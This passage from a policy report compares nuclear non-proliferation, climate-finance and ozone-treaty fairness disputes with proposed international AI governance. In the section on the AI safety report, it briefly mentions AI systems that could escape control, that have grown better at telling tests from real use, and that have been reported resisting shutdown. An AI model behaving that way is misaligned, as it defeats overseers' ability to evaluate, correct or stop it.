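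He considered resentment of unfair treatment the strongest reason to expect a link. The nuclear powers have asked other members to accept tighter inspections and limits on making nuclear fuel, but have not kept their side of the original bargain. People who feel cheated sometimes withhold cooperation even when doing so harms them. A government might therefore refuse to help enforce the treaty even though it doesn't want anyone else to get the bomb.

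Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, argues that security, economics and politics account for countries' decisions, and that American nuclear posture explains little or nothing once these are taken into account. This fits the broad history, in which the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 without an obvious rise in support for stricter rules. Knopf had already answered that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about whether the owners intend to keep some permanently. That is plausible, but intentions are much harder to measure than warheads, so his claim is also harder to refute.

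### The treaty in 2026

The nuclear powers have since given their critics more grounds for complaint. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026. A month earlier, Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, had urged the Trump administration to accept a Russian offer to extend it for a year. By May, the European Leadership Network (2026) had published advice on how nuclear-weapon states could support non-proliferation without the treaty. China, which once complained about other countries' arsenals, now has an estimated 620 warheads and is also bound by Article VI.

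NPT members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York from late April 2026, and on 22 May the conference president announced that they could not agree on a final document. It was the third failure in a row, and he called it "disastrous for this regime". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats at the meeting said the Americans insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

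The talks did not end over disarmament, so their failure does not show that resentment of the nuclear powers is breaking the treaty. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a meeting on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian power station it had occupied. Countries without the bomb still expressed general support for the treaty in New York. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

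Iran's experience may do more damage than the missing document. The international agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but Iran was still a member of the treaty when two nuclear-armed countries attacked sites that inspectors were supposed to be monitoring. Nobody has attacked North Korea, which announced its withdrawal and then built a bomb. A government that already distrusts the United States could conclude that accepting inspections does not keep it safe, and might apply that lesson to inspections of its data centres.

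### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because the differences show what will not work. One recurring case is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would have given up their own bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949.

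Hatz summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow saw the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain by keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The AI dispute looks more like 1946 than 1968, when the NPT was signed, since one country leads and its main rival expects to catch up. If the pattern held, Washington and Beijing would reach a serious agreement once they were roughly level, and might then use it against other countries. The Indian commentator MK already fears this outcome.

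The comparison is weaker on inspection. Uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which comes from a few factories and runs in large buildings that use a lot of power. But anyone with access to a finished model can copy it as a file, and the Fudan analysts' doubts about verifying a pause apply here too.

Countries would also lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. A country without the bomb can still have nuclear power stations and hospitals that use radioactive isotopes, as Article IV promises. Even with nuclear technology, peaceful and military uses were hard to separate, and India used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for a nuclear explosive. The same AI model might design a medicine, run a company's accounts and help to build its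 successor, so limiting dangerous models could also limit useful ones.

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, everyone could see what an atom bomb did, and no government could claim that the Americans had invented the danger. Even Mao built his policy on the assumption that the weapon worked. China, India and Brazil argued about who should hold the bomb and on what terms. We can therefore learn a good deal from nuclear history about objections to a remedy, but almost nothing about how a suspicious government treats a warning of something that has not yet happened.

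The source of the danger also differs. A warhead in an American silo is dangerous mainly if somebody decides to fire it, so it made some sense to limit how many governments could make that decision. An AI system might escape human control without anyone deciding that it should, and the systems most capable of doing so are in American laboratories. A treaty modelled on the NPT would be both less fair and less safe than one that applied the same rules to everyone, because it would impose inspections on countries that are years from building such a system and require only a promise to negotiate from the laboratories closest to building one.

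## Historical record: the dispute over fairness in climate treaties

In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, published *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A Case of Environmental Colonialism*. They attacked the World Resources Institute, an American research group, for ranking Brazil, China and India among the five countries that contributed most to global warming. They thought the ranking was mainly meant to blame poor countries and preserve existing global inequality.

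Chinese critics now say something similar about AI. The climate dispute also shows better than the nuclear one how governments treat a forecast, because in 1991 most of the damage was still to come.

### Dividing up what nature absorbs

Oceans, plants and soils absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit, and the rest builds up in the atmosphere. The WRI assigned each country part of the build-up in proportion to its emissions. Agarwal and Narain objected that this subtracted the same percentage from every country's emissions, so the biggest emitters got the most credit for oceans that belong to nobody. They divided the natural absorption equally among the world's people and held a country responsible only for what it emitted beyond its share.

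Suppose a poor country with 90 people emits 40 tonnes, a rich one with 10 people emits 60, and nature absorbs 50 of the 100. The WRI's method assigns 20 of the remaining 50 tonnes to the poor country and 30 to the rich one. The Indian method entitles the poor country to 45 tonnes of absorption. It emits only 40, so it is responsible for no excess. The rich country is entitled to 5 tonnes and exceeds that by 55. It could cover 5 of those 55 tonnes by buying the poor country's unused share, a trade Agarwal and Narain wanted to allow.

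The two methods gave very different results. The WRI attributed about 17% of the world's net greenhouse emissions to the United States and about 4% to India. Agarwal and Narain calculated that India, with 16.2% of the world's people, emitted carbon dioxide equal to 6% of what nature absorbed, while the United States, with 4.73% of the people, emitted 26%. India was therefore using little more than a third of its share by population, and the United States five and a half times its share. India's methane emissions were also within its share, at 14.4% of what nature absorbed, compared with 20% for the United States. Agarwal and Narain concluded that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate.

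The geographer Harold Brookfield replied, in *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, that Agarwal and Narain had themselves manipulated data ingeniously. He pointed out that their method would give developing countries ever larger quotas, since most of the world's population growth was there. The method also has a physical problem, because oceans and forests would absorb less carbon dioxide if emissions fell. They absorb so much now because the air already holds too much of it, so this absorption is not a fixed allowance that people can use indefinitely.

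But the WRI's method was no more scientific. Physicists can measure how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, but they can't determine whether an Indian and an American are entitled to equal shares of the ocean's capacity to absorb it. The WRI had answered that moral question without mentioning it. Agarwal and Narain also wanted to distinguish the "survival emissions" of poor farmers, whose rice fields and cattle give off methane, from the "luxury emissions" of people with large cars.

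### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments put a milder version of the idea into the UN climate convention, which they signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The convention says that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The responsibilities are common because everybody's emissions mix in the same air, but they differ because rich countries had emitted most of the greenhouse gases and had more money and technology to deal with climate change.

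Since the 1992 Rio summit, diplomats have argued over whether rich countries must do more because of their past emissions or because they are rich. Basing the obligation on past emissions makes it a debt, and the United States put on record at the summit that it accepted no liability. If the obligation depends on wealth, a poor country loses its exemption as it grows richer.

The convention lists the countries that had to act first, mainly the rich democracies of 1992 and the former communist states of Europe. They were to aim to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. How far developing countries acted would depend on how much money and technology they received. Like the NPT's cut-off date, the list has hardly changed, but it favours the countries that were behind. Singapore and Saudi Arabia, for example, still count as developing countries under the convention.

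The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emissions targets for industrialised countries but none for developing countries. Industrialised countries had to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008–2012, and the American target was a 7% cut.

Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited American emissions unless developing countries accepted limits in the same period. Senators feared that factories would move abroad and pollute there instead. They expected developing countries to overtake the rich ones in total emissions as early as 2015, and developing countries' emissions did rise relative to those of rich countries. But the average American then emitted about twenty times as much carbon dioxide as the average Indian. President Clinton signed the protocol but never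 sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world.

American politicians suspected that the treaty would help their competitors, while Indian and Chinese officials suspected that a treaty without the exemption would hold them back. Both suspicions were about economic rivalry, and both could be reasonable, depending on the treaty's terms.

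At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries proposed that the world halve its emissions by 2050 and that they themselves cut by 80%. Mark Lynas, a British writer who was in the room as an adviser to the Maldives, reported that a Chinese delegate insisted on removing both figures. China objected because the two figures together implied a limit on developing countries, including itself. If rich and developing countries each emit 50 units, halving the total leaves 50. Rich countries would keep 10 after cutting by 80%, leaving developing countries with 40, a fifth less than before, for a growing population that was still building its roads and power stations. The resulting accord let each country list its own actions.

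The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept that approach and applied it to everyone. Each country writes its own target, reports on it and is supposed to strengthen it every five years, and nobody can punish a country that misses its target. The agreement keeps the old principle but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", borrowed from a joint American and Chinese announcement the year before. Rich countries still have to provide money. Suspicious governments could accept these terms, but the targets countries chose have never added up to what the agreement's temperature goal requires.

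### Accepting the science while refusing the cuts

The evidence for human-caused warming was much weaker in 1991 than it is now. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had reported in 1990 that the warming observed so far might be natural, and that certainty would probably take another decade or more. Agarwal and Narain could have attacked the forecast, but they focused on how blame was divided.

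Indian officials mostly did the same. Shortly before the first conference under the convention, in March 1995, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other delegation heads. In the letter, reprinted in Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995), he complained of a lack of significant progress. Nath wanted countries to converge on equal use of the atmosphere per person, a demand that would make little sense if he thought the problem was imaginary.

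There were exceptions. In November 2009, weeks before Copenhagen, India's environment ministry published a paper in which the geologist V. K. Raina doubted that climate change was causing Himalayan glaciers to retreat. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, also an Indian, called it "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that its own statement that the glaciers could vanish by 2035 was wrong. By then the minister, Jairam Ramesh, had set up a network of Indian scientists so that the country would not depend on the IPCC alone. In 2010 the network confirmed the rest of the warning, projecting that India would be nearly two degrees warmer by the 2030s than in the 1970s.

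Some in China went further and questioned the science itself. In January 2010 Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, said that some scientists attributed warming to natural cycles and that people should keep an open mind. Ding Zhongli, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that the link between carbon dioxide and temperature was less certain than the IPCC said. He had also calculated that the main proposals for dividing up future emissions would let people in rich countries emit much more than people in poor ones. *Low-Carbon Plot*, a popular Chinese book published in 2010, presented the whole subject of climate change as a Western attack on China.

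These remarks came when rich countries were pressing China hardest, which makes them look like posturing or motivated belief. They did not become policy. The government had published a national assessment in 2006 that warned of falling harvests, and it kept setting targets. *Der Spiegel* later obtained a recording of a closed meeting at Copenhagen in which the Chinese vice foreign minister He Yafei blamed the catastrophe on the rich countries' two centuries of industry. This matched China's public position, though he was still bargaining with foreign leaders.

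The most persistent official doubts have come from countries rich in fossil fuels. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge when he rejected Kyoto. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Donald Trump had written in 2012 that the concept of global warming was "created by and for the Chinese" to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. He later called this a joke, but in 2025 he told the UN that climate change was a con job. His 2012 claim was a crude version of the accusation that climate warnings are meant to hold back economic rivals, although his country was the one ahead.

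By June 2026 many governments were defending climate research together. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that they criticised "coordinated attacks" on science by people with fossil-fuel interests.

### What the rich countries paid

At Copenhagen the rich countries also promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the official count. It recorded $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, the first year the total exceeded the goal. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. The two-year delay eroded trust in the negotiations, according to *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* (2024).

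Whether the goal has been met depends on what one counts. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) tried to trace the money for 2024 to actual payments. They excluded $35.1 billion of export credits and private investment, for which there are no payment records. Another $11.9 billion did not appear in the providers' own project records, and donors had committed $29.2 billion more than they paid out that year. These deductions left $60.4 billion, though about half of the $29.2 billion should still arrive, since projects take years.

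Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* instead corrects for loans, which the official count includes at face value even though borrowers have to repay them. If a government lends $100 million on terms that save the borrower $30 million compared with an ordinary loan, Oxfam counts only the $30 million.

| Way of counting money for 2024 | Amount |
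|---|---|
| Official total, OECD | $136.7 billion |
| Official total for public money only | $101.6 billion |
| Public money traced to payments, Rivera and colleagues | $60.4 billion |
| Value to the recipient, Oxfam | $33–45 billion |

None of these figures is simply false. The 2009 promise was to "mobilise" money from public and private sources, and that wording covers loans. But a minister who took it to mean $100 billion in aid has reason to feel cheated. The poorest countries got little by any count. According to the OECD, low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, less than in 2022.

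In November 2024 governments agreed on a new climate-finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead, and called on everyone to help raise $1.3 trillion. India's negotiator, Chandni Raina, called the result an optical illusion moments after the chair declared it adopted. The first official review is due in 2028, but the start has been poor. Most donors' earlier pledges ran out in 2025. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that new pledges of public money come to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion. Britain is the only major donor to have made a new multi-year pledge. The United States has withdrawn from international climate efforts, and nobody expects money from it.

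This record is much stronger evidence that rich countries broke their promises than that they tried to stop poorer countries from catching up. Governments fail to pay because voters dislike foreign aid, budgets are tight and wars are expensive, not necessarily because they plan to keep India poor. If rich countries wanted the treaties to restrain their competitors, the treaties failed badly. Developing countries had no binding limits under Kyoto and choose their own under Paris, and in those decades China became the world's largest manufacturer.

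Restrictions on lending fit the accusation better, because a country that can't borrow for a power station loses something definite, whatever the lender's reasons. In the 2010s the World Bank and several Western governments stopped most support for coal power abroad, and later restricted oil and gas projects. In 2021 Nigeria's vice-president, Yemi Osinbajo, objected in *Foreign Affairs* that rich countries were denying Africa gas power stations while they burned gas at home.

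### The carbon border charge

The European Union makes factories buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. To stop them losing business to countries without that cost, it gave many of them free permits, which also weakened their incentive to cut emissions. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) replaces the free permits with a charge on imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) describes it as protection against competition from countries with lower carbon costs. The mechanism took full effect in January 2026, and the EU will phase out the free permits and raise the charge to match by 2034.

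If an Indian mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel, and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne, the importer will owe €160 once the system is complete. If the mill has already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide in India, the importer will owe €140, and the Indian government will have collected the other €20.

India and China say that the EU's carbon border levy is protectionist and makes producers in poor countries pay a rich country's carbon price, contrary to the principle of differentiated responsibilities. European countries built their own steel industries on coal without paying for the carbon, so the parallel with List's image of kicking away the ladder is good. The EU also keeps the revenue. Small exporters suffer most from the paperwork. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes added costs,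 compliance problems and weaker European demand among small Indian steel firms. Liu Dian made the same objection to AI safety audits.

The EU replies that European mills pay the same price, that it deducts carbon prices paid elsewhere, and that without the charge production would move to dirtier plants and the climate would gain nothing. This reply is strong, because the EU charges steel from rich countries too, and a clean Indian mill pays less than a dirty Turkish one. The American chip rules of November 2026, by contrast, largely exempt buyers according to where their headquarters are, so the border charge looks much more like a rule aimed at the danger itself. But it can still slow Indian industry, and European steelmakers still benefit from it.

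The objectors have made some progress in the climate talks. OGN News reports that the 2025 conference in Brazil produced the first mention of trade measures in a main conference decision and set up three annual dialogues on trade. But the negotiators removed a sentence expressing concern about the European charge. Yicai Global's *China Seeks Public Feedback on Impact of EU Expansion* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 China's Commerce Ministry began asking the public whether the charge, which the EU is considering extending to 417 more products from 2028, breaks trade rules.

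Meanwhile, both countries have been building carbon markets. At talks in New Delhi in October 2026, Indian officials told the EU that they had set emission targets for 490 industrial units. The two sides agreed to keep working on how Europe should recognise foreign carbon prices, as IANS's *India, EU agree to continue talks on CBAM issue* (2026) reports. India had other reasons to set up a carbon market, but the charge gives it a good one even if it thinks the charge is unjust, because any carbon price that Indian mills pay at home goes to the Indian government rather than the EU.

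### Antalya, November 2026

At the latest climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, India repeated the argument it has made since the 1990s. It called for equity and differentiated responsibilities in its opening statement, according to Governance Now's *India reaffirms commitment to climate multilateralism* (2026). Its minister, Bhupender Yadav, later said that the Global South could not carry the burden of historical emissions, according to a Hindustan Times headline.

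The COP31 climate conference ended on 22 November without agreement on its main text, the Antalya Pact. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries very exposed to climate damage rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained about money instead, including the lack of a decision on $120 billion for adapting to a hotter climate.

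Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. By their account, groups with more than 100 developing countries opposed including a roadmap away from fossil fuels in the text, and one negotiator called the Europeans hypocrites for buying African gas. But Fiji and Panama sided with the Europeans in the final argument. The Global South was divided, roughly between countries that most fear rising seas or storms and countries that most fear losing coal, oil and gas.

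The science was hardly in dispute. According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the draft acknowledged that temperatures will probably pass 1.5 degrees in the coming years and that the remaining room for emissions is shrinking fast. Many developing countries said in the closing session that they would have accepted this text. They would not, however, sign an instruction to give up the fuels their economies run on.

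### Whether positions followed interest

Under Agarwal and Narain's method, which divides the Earth's natural carbon sinks among countries by population, China now emits more than its share. The oceans and land absorb about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2024 China emitted about 12 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, the United States about 5 billion and India about 3 billion.

| Country and date | Share of world population | Emissions as a share of natural absorption | Multiple of its fair share |
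|---|---|---|---|
| India, in the 1991 pamphlet | 16.2% | 6% | 0.4 |
| United States, in the 1991 pamphlet | 4.7% | 26% | 5.5 |
| India, 2024 | 18% | 14% | 0.8 |
| United States, 2024 | 4% | 23% | 5–6 |
| China, 2024 | 17% | 55% | 3 |

The comparison is rough because the 1991 figures include deforestation and the later ones do not. India is still within its share, so its principle and its interest have supported the same position for 35 years. Its consistency is therefore little evidence of which one it follows.

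China is a more informative case because its interests changed. It overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006 and now emits more per person than the EU. It also makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and leads in batteries and electric cars, so it benefits when other countries buy them. Its promises grew over the same period. In 2009 it offered only to emit less for each unit of economic output. It then pledged in 2014 that its emissions would peak around 2030, in 2020 that it would reach carbon neutrality before 2060, and in 2025 that it would cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035.

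The scientific evidence also grew stronger, smog made coal unpopular in Chinese cities, and solar power became about 90% cheaper in a decade, so even a government with fixed beliefs would have promised more. China's position shifted where its factories stood to gain, but barely where its treasury would have had to pay. It lends and gives a good deal to poorer countries, but still insists that, as a developing country, it has no duty to. Self-interest seems to explain a large part of what China would agree to, and surveys of climate negotiators have found some sign that it also affects which fairness rules people favour. It explains much less of what Chinese officials believed about the climate, since they accepted the danger well before it was profitable to do so.

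### What AI lacks

Suspicious governments could accept the climate warnings partly because they did not have to take them from a rival. The IPCC draws its authors from around the world, and an Indian chaired it from 2002 to 2015. Governments also approve the summary of each report line by line, which gives them a chance to interfere. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia got a statement of confidence toned down, and in 2014 developing countries had charts removed that grouped emissions by national income. But once a government has approved the summary, it can hardly dismiss the findings as an American trick. It can also check them, because any country can measure carbon dioxide and temperature on its own territory.

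The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya, have named people to its advisory panel. The first full edition, published in January 2025, found good evidence for some harms, such as fraud and fake images, but recorded wide disagreement among specialists about whether loss of control was likely or even plausible. The February 2026 edition, which had more than 100 contributors, judged that AI systems could not yet escape control, although they were improving at some of the skills required and had become better at telling a test from real use. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not this one.

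Governments nominate experts for the AI report but do not approve its wording, so its conclusions are freer from politics, but a Chinese or Indian minister can ignore them without breaking a commitment. The UN's newer scientific panel has a more balanced membership but is only starting its work. Both the report and the panel depend heavily on companies for evidence about the strongest models. China's regulators had to take their examples of AI systems resisting shutdown from industry reports, whereas India could send its own geologists to examine the glaciers. Similar checks by Chinese laboratories on their own models would probably do more to settle doubts in Beijing than another international report.

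AI assessments also go out of date faster than climate assessments. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce an assessment, which works because the climate changes slowly. The AI report of February 2026 was out of date by the time of the Hugging Face incident that summer.

Governments can still agree on a treaty before the science is settled. They signed the climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate, and knowledge about loss of control of AI is now closer to that stage than to the certainty of climate science in the 2020s. The treaty they could agree on was weak and placed almost no limits on poorer countries. This was tolerable for the climate because every tonne of emissions does a little harm, so a cut anywhere helps a little. An AI agreement could exempt Kenya or Brazil at almost no risk, since neither is close to building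 a dangerous system, but it could not exempt China for twenty years, because a single system that escaped control in one country might undo the restraint of all the others.

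## Cases where leaders paid for restraint, and offers made on AI

Rich countries were slow to pay for climate action but quicker to pay for protecting the ozone layer. China and India refused to join the ozone treaty in 1987 but joined a few years later, once rich countries had agreed to bear the cost.

### Why China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty

The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. In 1974 two scientists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into this layer and destroy it. British researchers later found a hole in it over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1999.

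Poorer countries could delay their cuts by ten years and meanwhile raise their consumption to 0.3 kilograms per person, as Gallagher explained in a law journal in 1991. For China, with 1.1 billion people, that meant 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of what the world produced annually in the early 1970s.

But the cuts would come eventually, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol contained only vague promises of help. According to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, China had twelve factories making CFCs by 1989 and India had four. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of the CFCs. Neither China nor India saw why it should pay to solve a problem that others had caused.

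Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* uses 1997 interviews with officials to describe the argument inside the Chinese government over whether to join the treaty. The chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would close its new factories, and the planning commission feared for economic growth. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join because treaty members would stop buying refrigerators containing CFCs from non-members. The ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty provided money and technology.

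China accepted that the danger from ozone loss was real but objected to the cost of preventing it. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone loss in 1984, and this work prompted China to send observers to ozone talks in Rome in 1986, before anyone had offered it money. Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency who said that the Chinese would "suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would go on making ozone-depleting chemicals because it wanted to modernise.

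India's complaint was closer to an accusation of ladder-kicking. Its officials feared having to buy CFC substitutes that only foreign companies could make, and saw this as "green imperialism", the use of environmental rules for economic or political gain. They had some reason to worry, because the American company DuPont made a quarter of the world's CFCs and was also developing the substitutes. The danger was real, but DuPont stood to profit from it.

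### What the London meeting offered

India and China were in a strong bargaining position because together they could undo everyone else's cuts. Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist, wrote at the time that India's CFC use was growing by 30% a year and that China planned to supply refrigerators to 200 million households. In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and rewrote it.

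Under the UN Environment Programme's *Decision II/8*, rich countries would now pay into a fund that met "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of doing without CFCs. If a refrigerator cost $100 to make with CFCs and $104 with a substitute, the fund could cover the $4 difference for a transition period. The money had to come on top of existing aid.

UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) puts the fund at $160 million over three years, plus up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The text does not name China and India, but the head of UNEP had just told the meeting that two industrialising nations with over a third of mankind needed incentives to join, so the delegates almost certainly understood that the $80 million was for those two countries.

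Rich countries also promised to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". The new goal was to end CFC use by 2000 in rich countries and, with the ten-year delay, by 2010 in poorer ones. If a poorer country reported that it could not comply because the money or technology had not arrived, the other members had to consider the matter before starting proceedings against it.

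Poorer countries also gained an equal say over the money. UNEP's *Annex IV* set up a committee of seven poorer and seven richer countries to run the fund. If they could not agree, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so the United States, which contributed a quarter of the money, could not outvote the countries receiving it.

India's delegate said the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

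### What the payment shows

Even if China and India had received the whole $80 million, it would have come to only about four cents per person over three years. The open-ended promise to cover their costs probably influenced them more, as did the clause that excused them if the promise was not kept. In 1996 China still said it would meet its obligations provided it received enough money and technology.

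China's change of position fits a country that accepted the danger but disputed the cost. Chinese scientists were studying the problem before the fund existed, and the ministries argued among themselves about costs, which is better evidence of this than the payment alone. India's beliefs are harder to judge because fewer of its scientists pressed the issue and its objection was partly about sovereignty. The activist Vandana Shiva was still writing about green imperialism in 1993, after India had joined.

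The two countries may have joined for other reasons. Gallagher considered the trade restrictions the main incentive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and, under the London text, stop exporting to them in 1993. China imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, so staying out would have hurt it. The 1987 treaty already restricted trade, and neither country had joined. But the deadlines were still distant in 1987. By 1990 they were close, so the threat had grown at the same time as the offer.

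Substitutes had also become available sooner than the chemical companies had predicted, which made the change cheaper. The evidence was stronger too, because in 1988 an international panel conclusively tied CFCs to ozone loss. Zhao and Ortolano still regard the fund as the main incentive, but they also give weight to China's wish to look responsible and its environment agency's wish for more power.

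In a later dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide, an offer of money did not persuade China to give up something it could not yet replace. When Zhao and Ortolano published their article in 2003, China had not ratified the amendments restricting methyl bromide, although it needed to ratify them to get most of the related aid. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly feared the effect on farming and tobacco, and the government wanted to test the alternatives in Chinese conditions first.

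The rich countries also paid less readily after the others had joined. *The phase continues* (1995), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million. Some experts told Zhao and Ortolano that contributions slowed once the poorer countries had ratified. But the fund survived, and the trade publication Refindustry has since reported a $1 billion replenishment, the fund's largest until then.

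Payment was also easier to accept because the treaty required every country to stop using CFCs, and the rich ones stopped first, in 1996. China became the world's largest producer of CFCs that year, so the treaty could hardly have been a device to keep the leaders ahead. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy this success, since consumers neither noticed nor cared which coolant their refrigerators used. One large contributor also insisted in London that the fund should not set a precedent.

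### Atoms for Peace

The United States tried a different kind of sharing with nuclear technology. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the UN that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. Under this programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to many countries and trained their scientists. The NPT later offered this kind of sharing in return for a promise not to build bombs.

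Some of the help was useful for bombs too. The Canadian-built reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion used American heavy water, and Indian engineers separated the plutonium by a method the United States had declassified. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes have rarely gone on to build a bomb, partly because these programmes attract scrutiny and depend on foreign suppliers. Both findings may be right, since the same help can make a bomb easier to build and riskier to pursue.

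The ozone fund could hand out as much of the new coolant as people wanted because it replaced the dangerous one. Sharing nuclear technology is riskier because a reactor does not replace a bomb, and the reactors and fuel plants that give a country the most independence also bring it closest to having a bomb.

AI is more like the reactor. A large cluster of advanced chips lets a country try to build a frontier model, while a short training course teaches its officials little about how to do so. A state that suspects the leader of holding it back will therefore most want what the leader has most reason to withhold. One compromise is to let a country use a model or chips remotely without owning them. The owner can then watch for misuse and cut off access, but a state that fears dependence will object to that control.

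### Who has offered what on AI

The accusation contains four claims: the danger is invented, it is exaggerated, the remedy keeps countries in their current ranking, and the people giving the warning benefit. Money and access are mostly relevant to the claim about ranking.

| Offer | From whom | Has a government offered it? | Claim it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and open models | China | Yes | Lock-in, but only by the United States |
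| Access to American models | G7 governments | Under discussion, for "trusted partners" | Lock-in, for those included |
| International fund | UN secretary-general | No, it is a UN proposal | Lock-in, for poorer countries |
| Shared laboratory | European Commission | Yes, for Europeans | Lock-in, for those included |
| Shared safety standards | People at a Shanghai conference | No | Exaggeration and lock-in |
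| Equal limits on the leader | Independent researchers | No | Lock-in and the warner's benefit |
| Verification built into chips | Independent researchers | No | Lock-in through cheating |

### Models and computing power

China has made the most visible offer. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xi Jinping used the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July to promise training places and cooperation centres with the African Union and the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN. Xi also praised open-source AI, which a country can keep using whatever the provider later decides.

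Critics see this as a bid for influence. They think China's new cooperation organisation will set technical standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese systems before the UN can agree on anything binding. Graylin agrees with them about China's intentions, but points out that the organisation's programme closely matches what the UN wants to provide. Graylin would rather the United States engage with the organisation than boycott it. This seems sensible, because a country can gain a lot from a free model even if the giver hopes for its vote.

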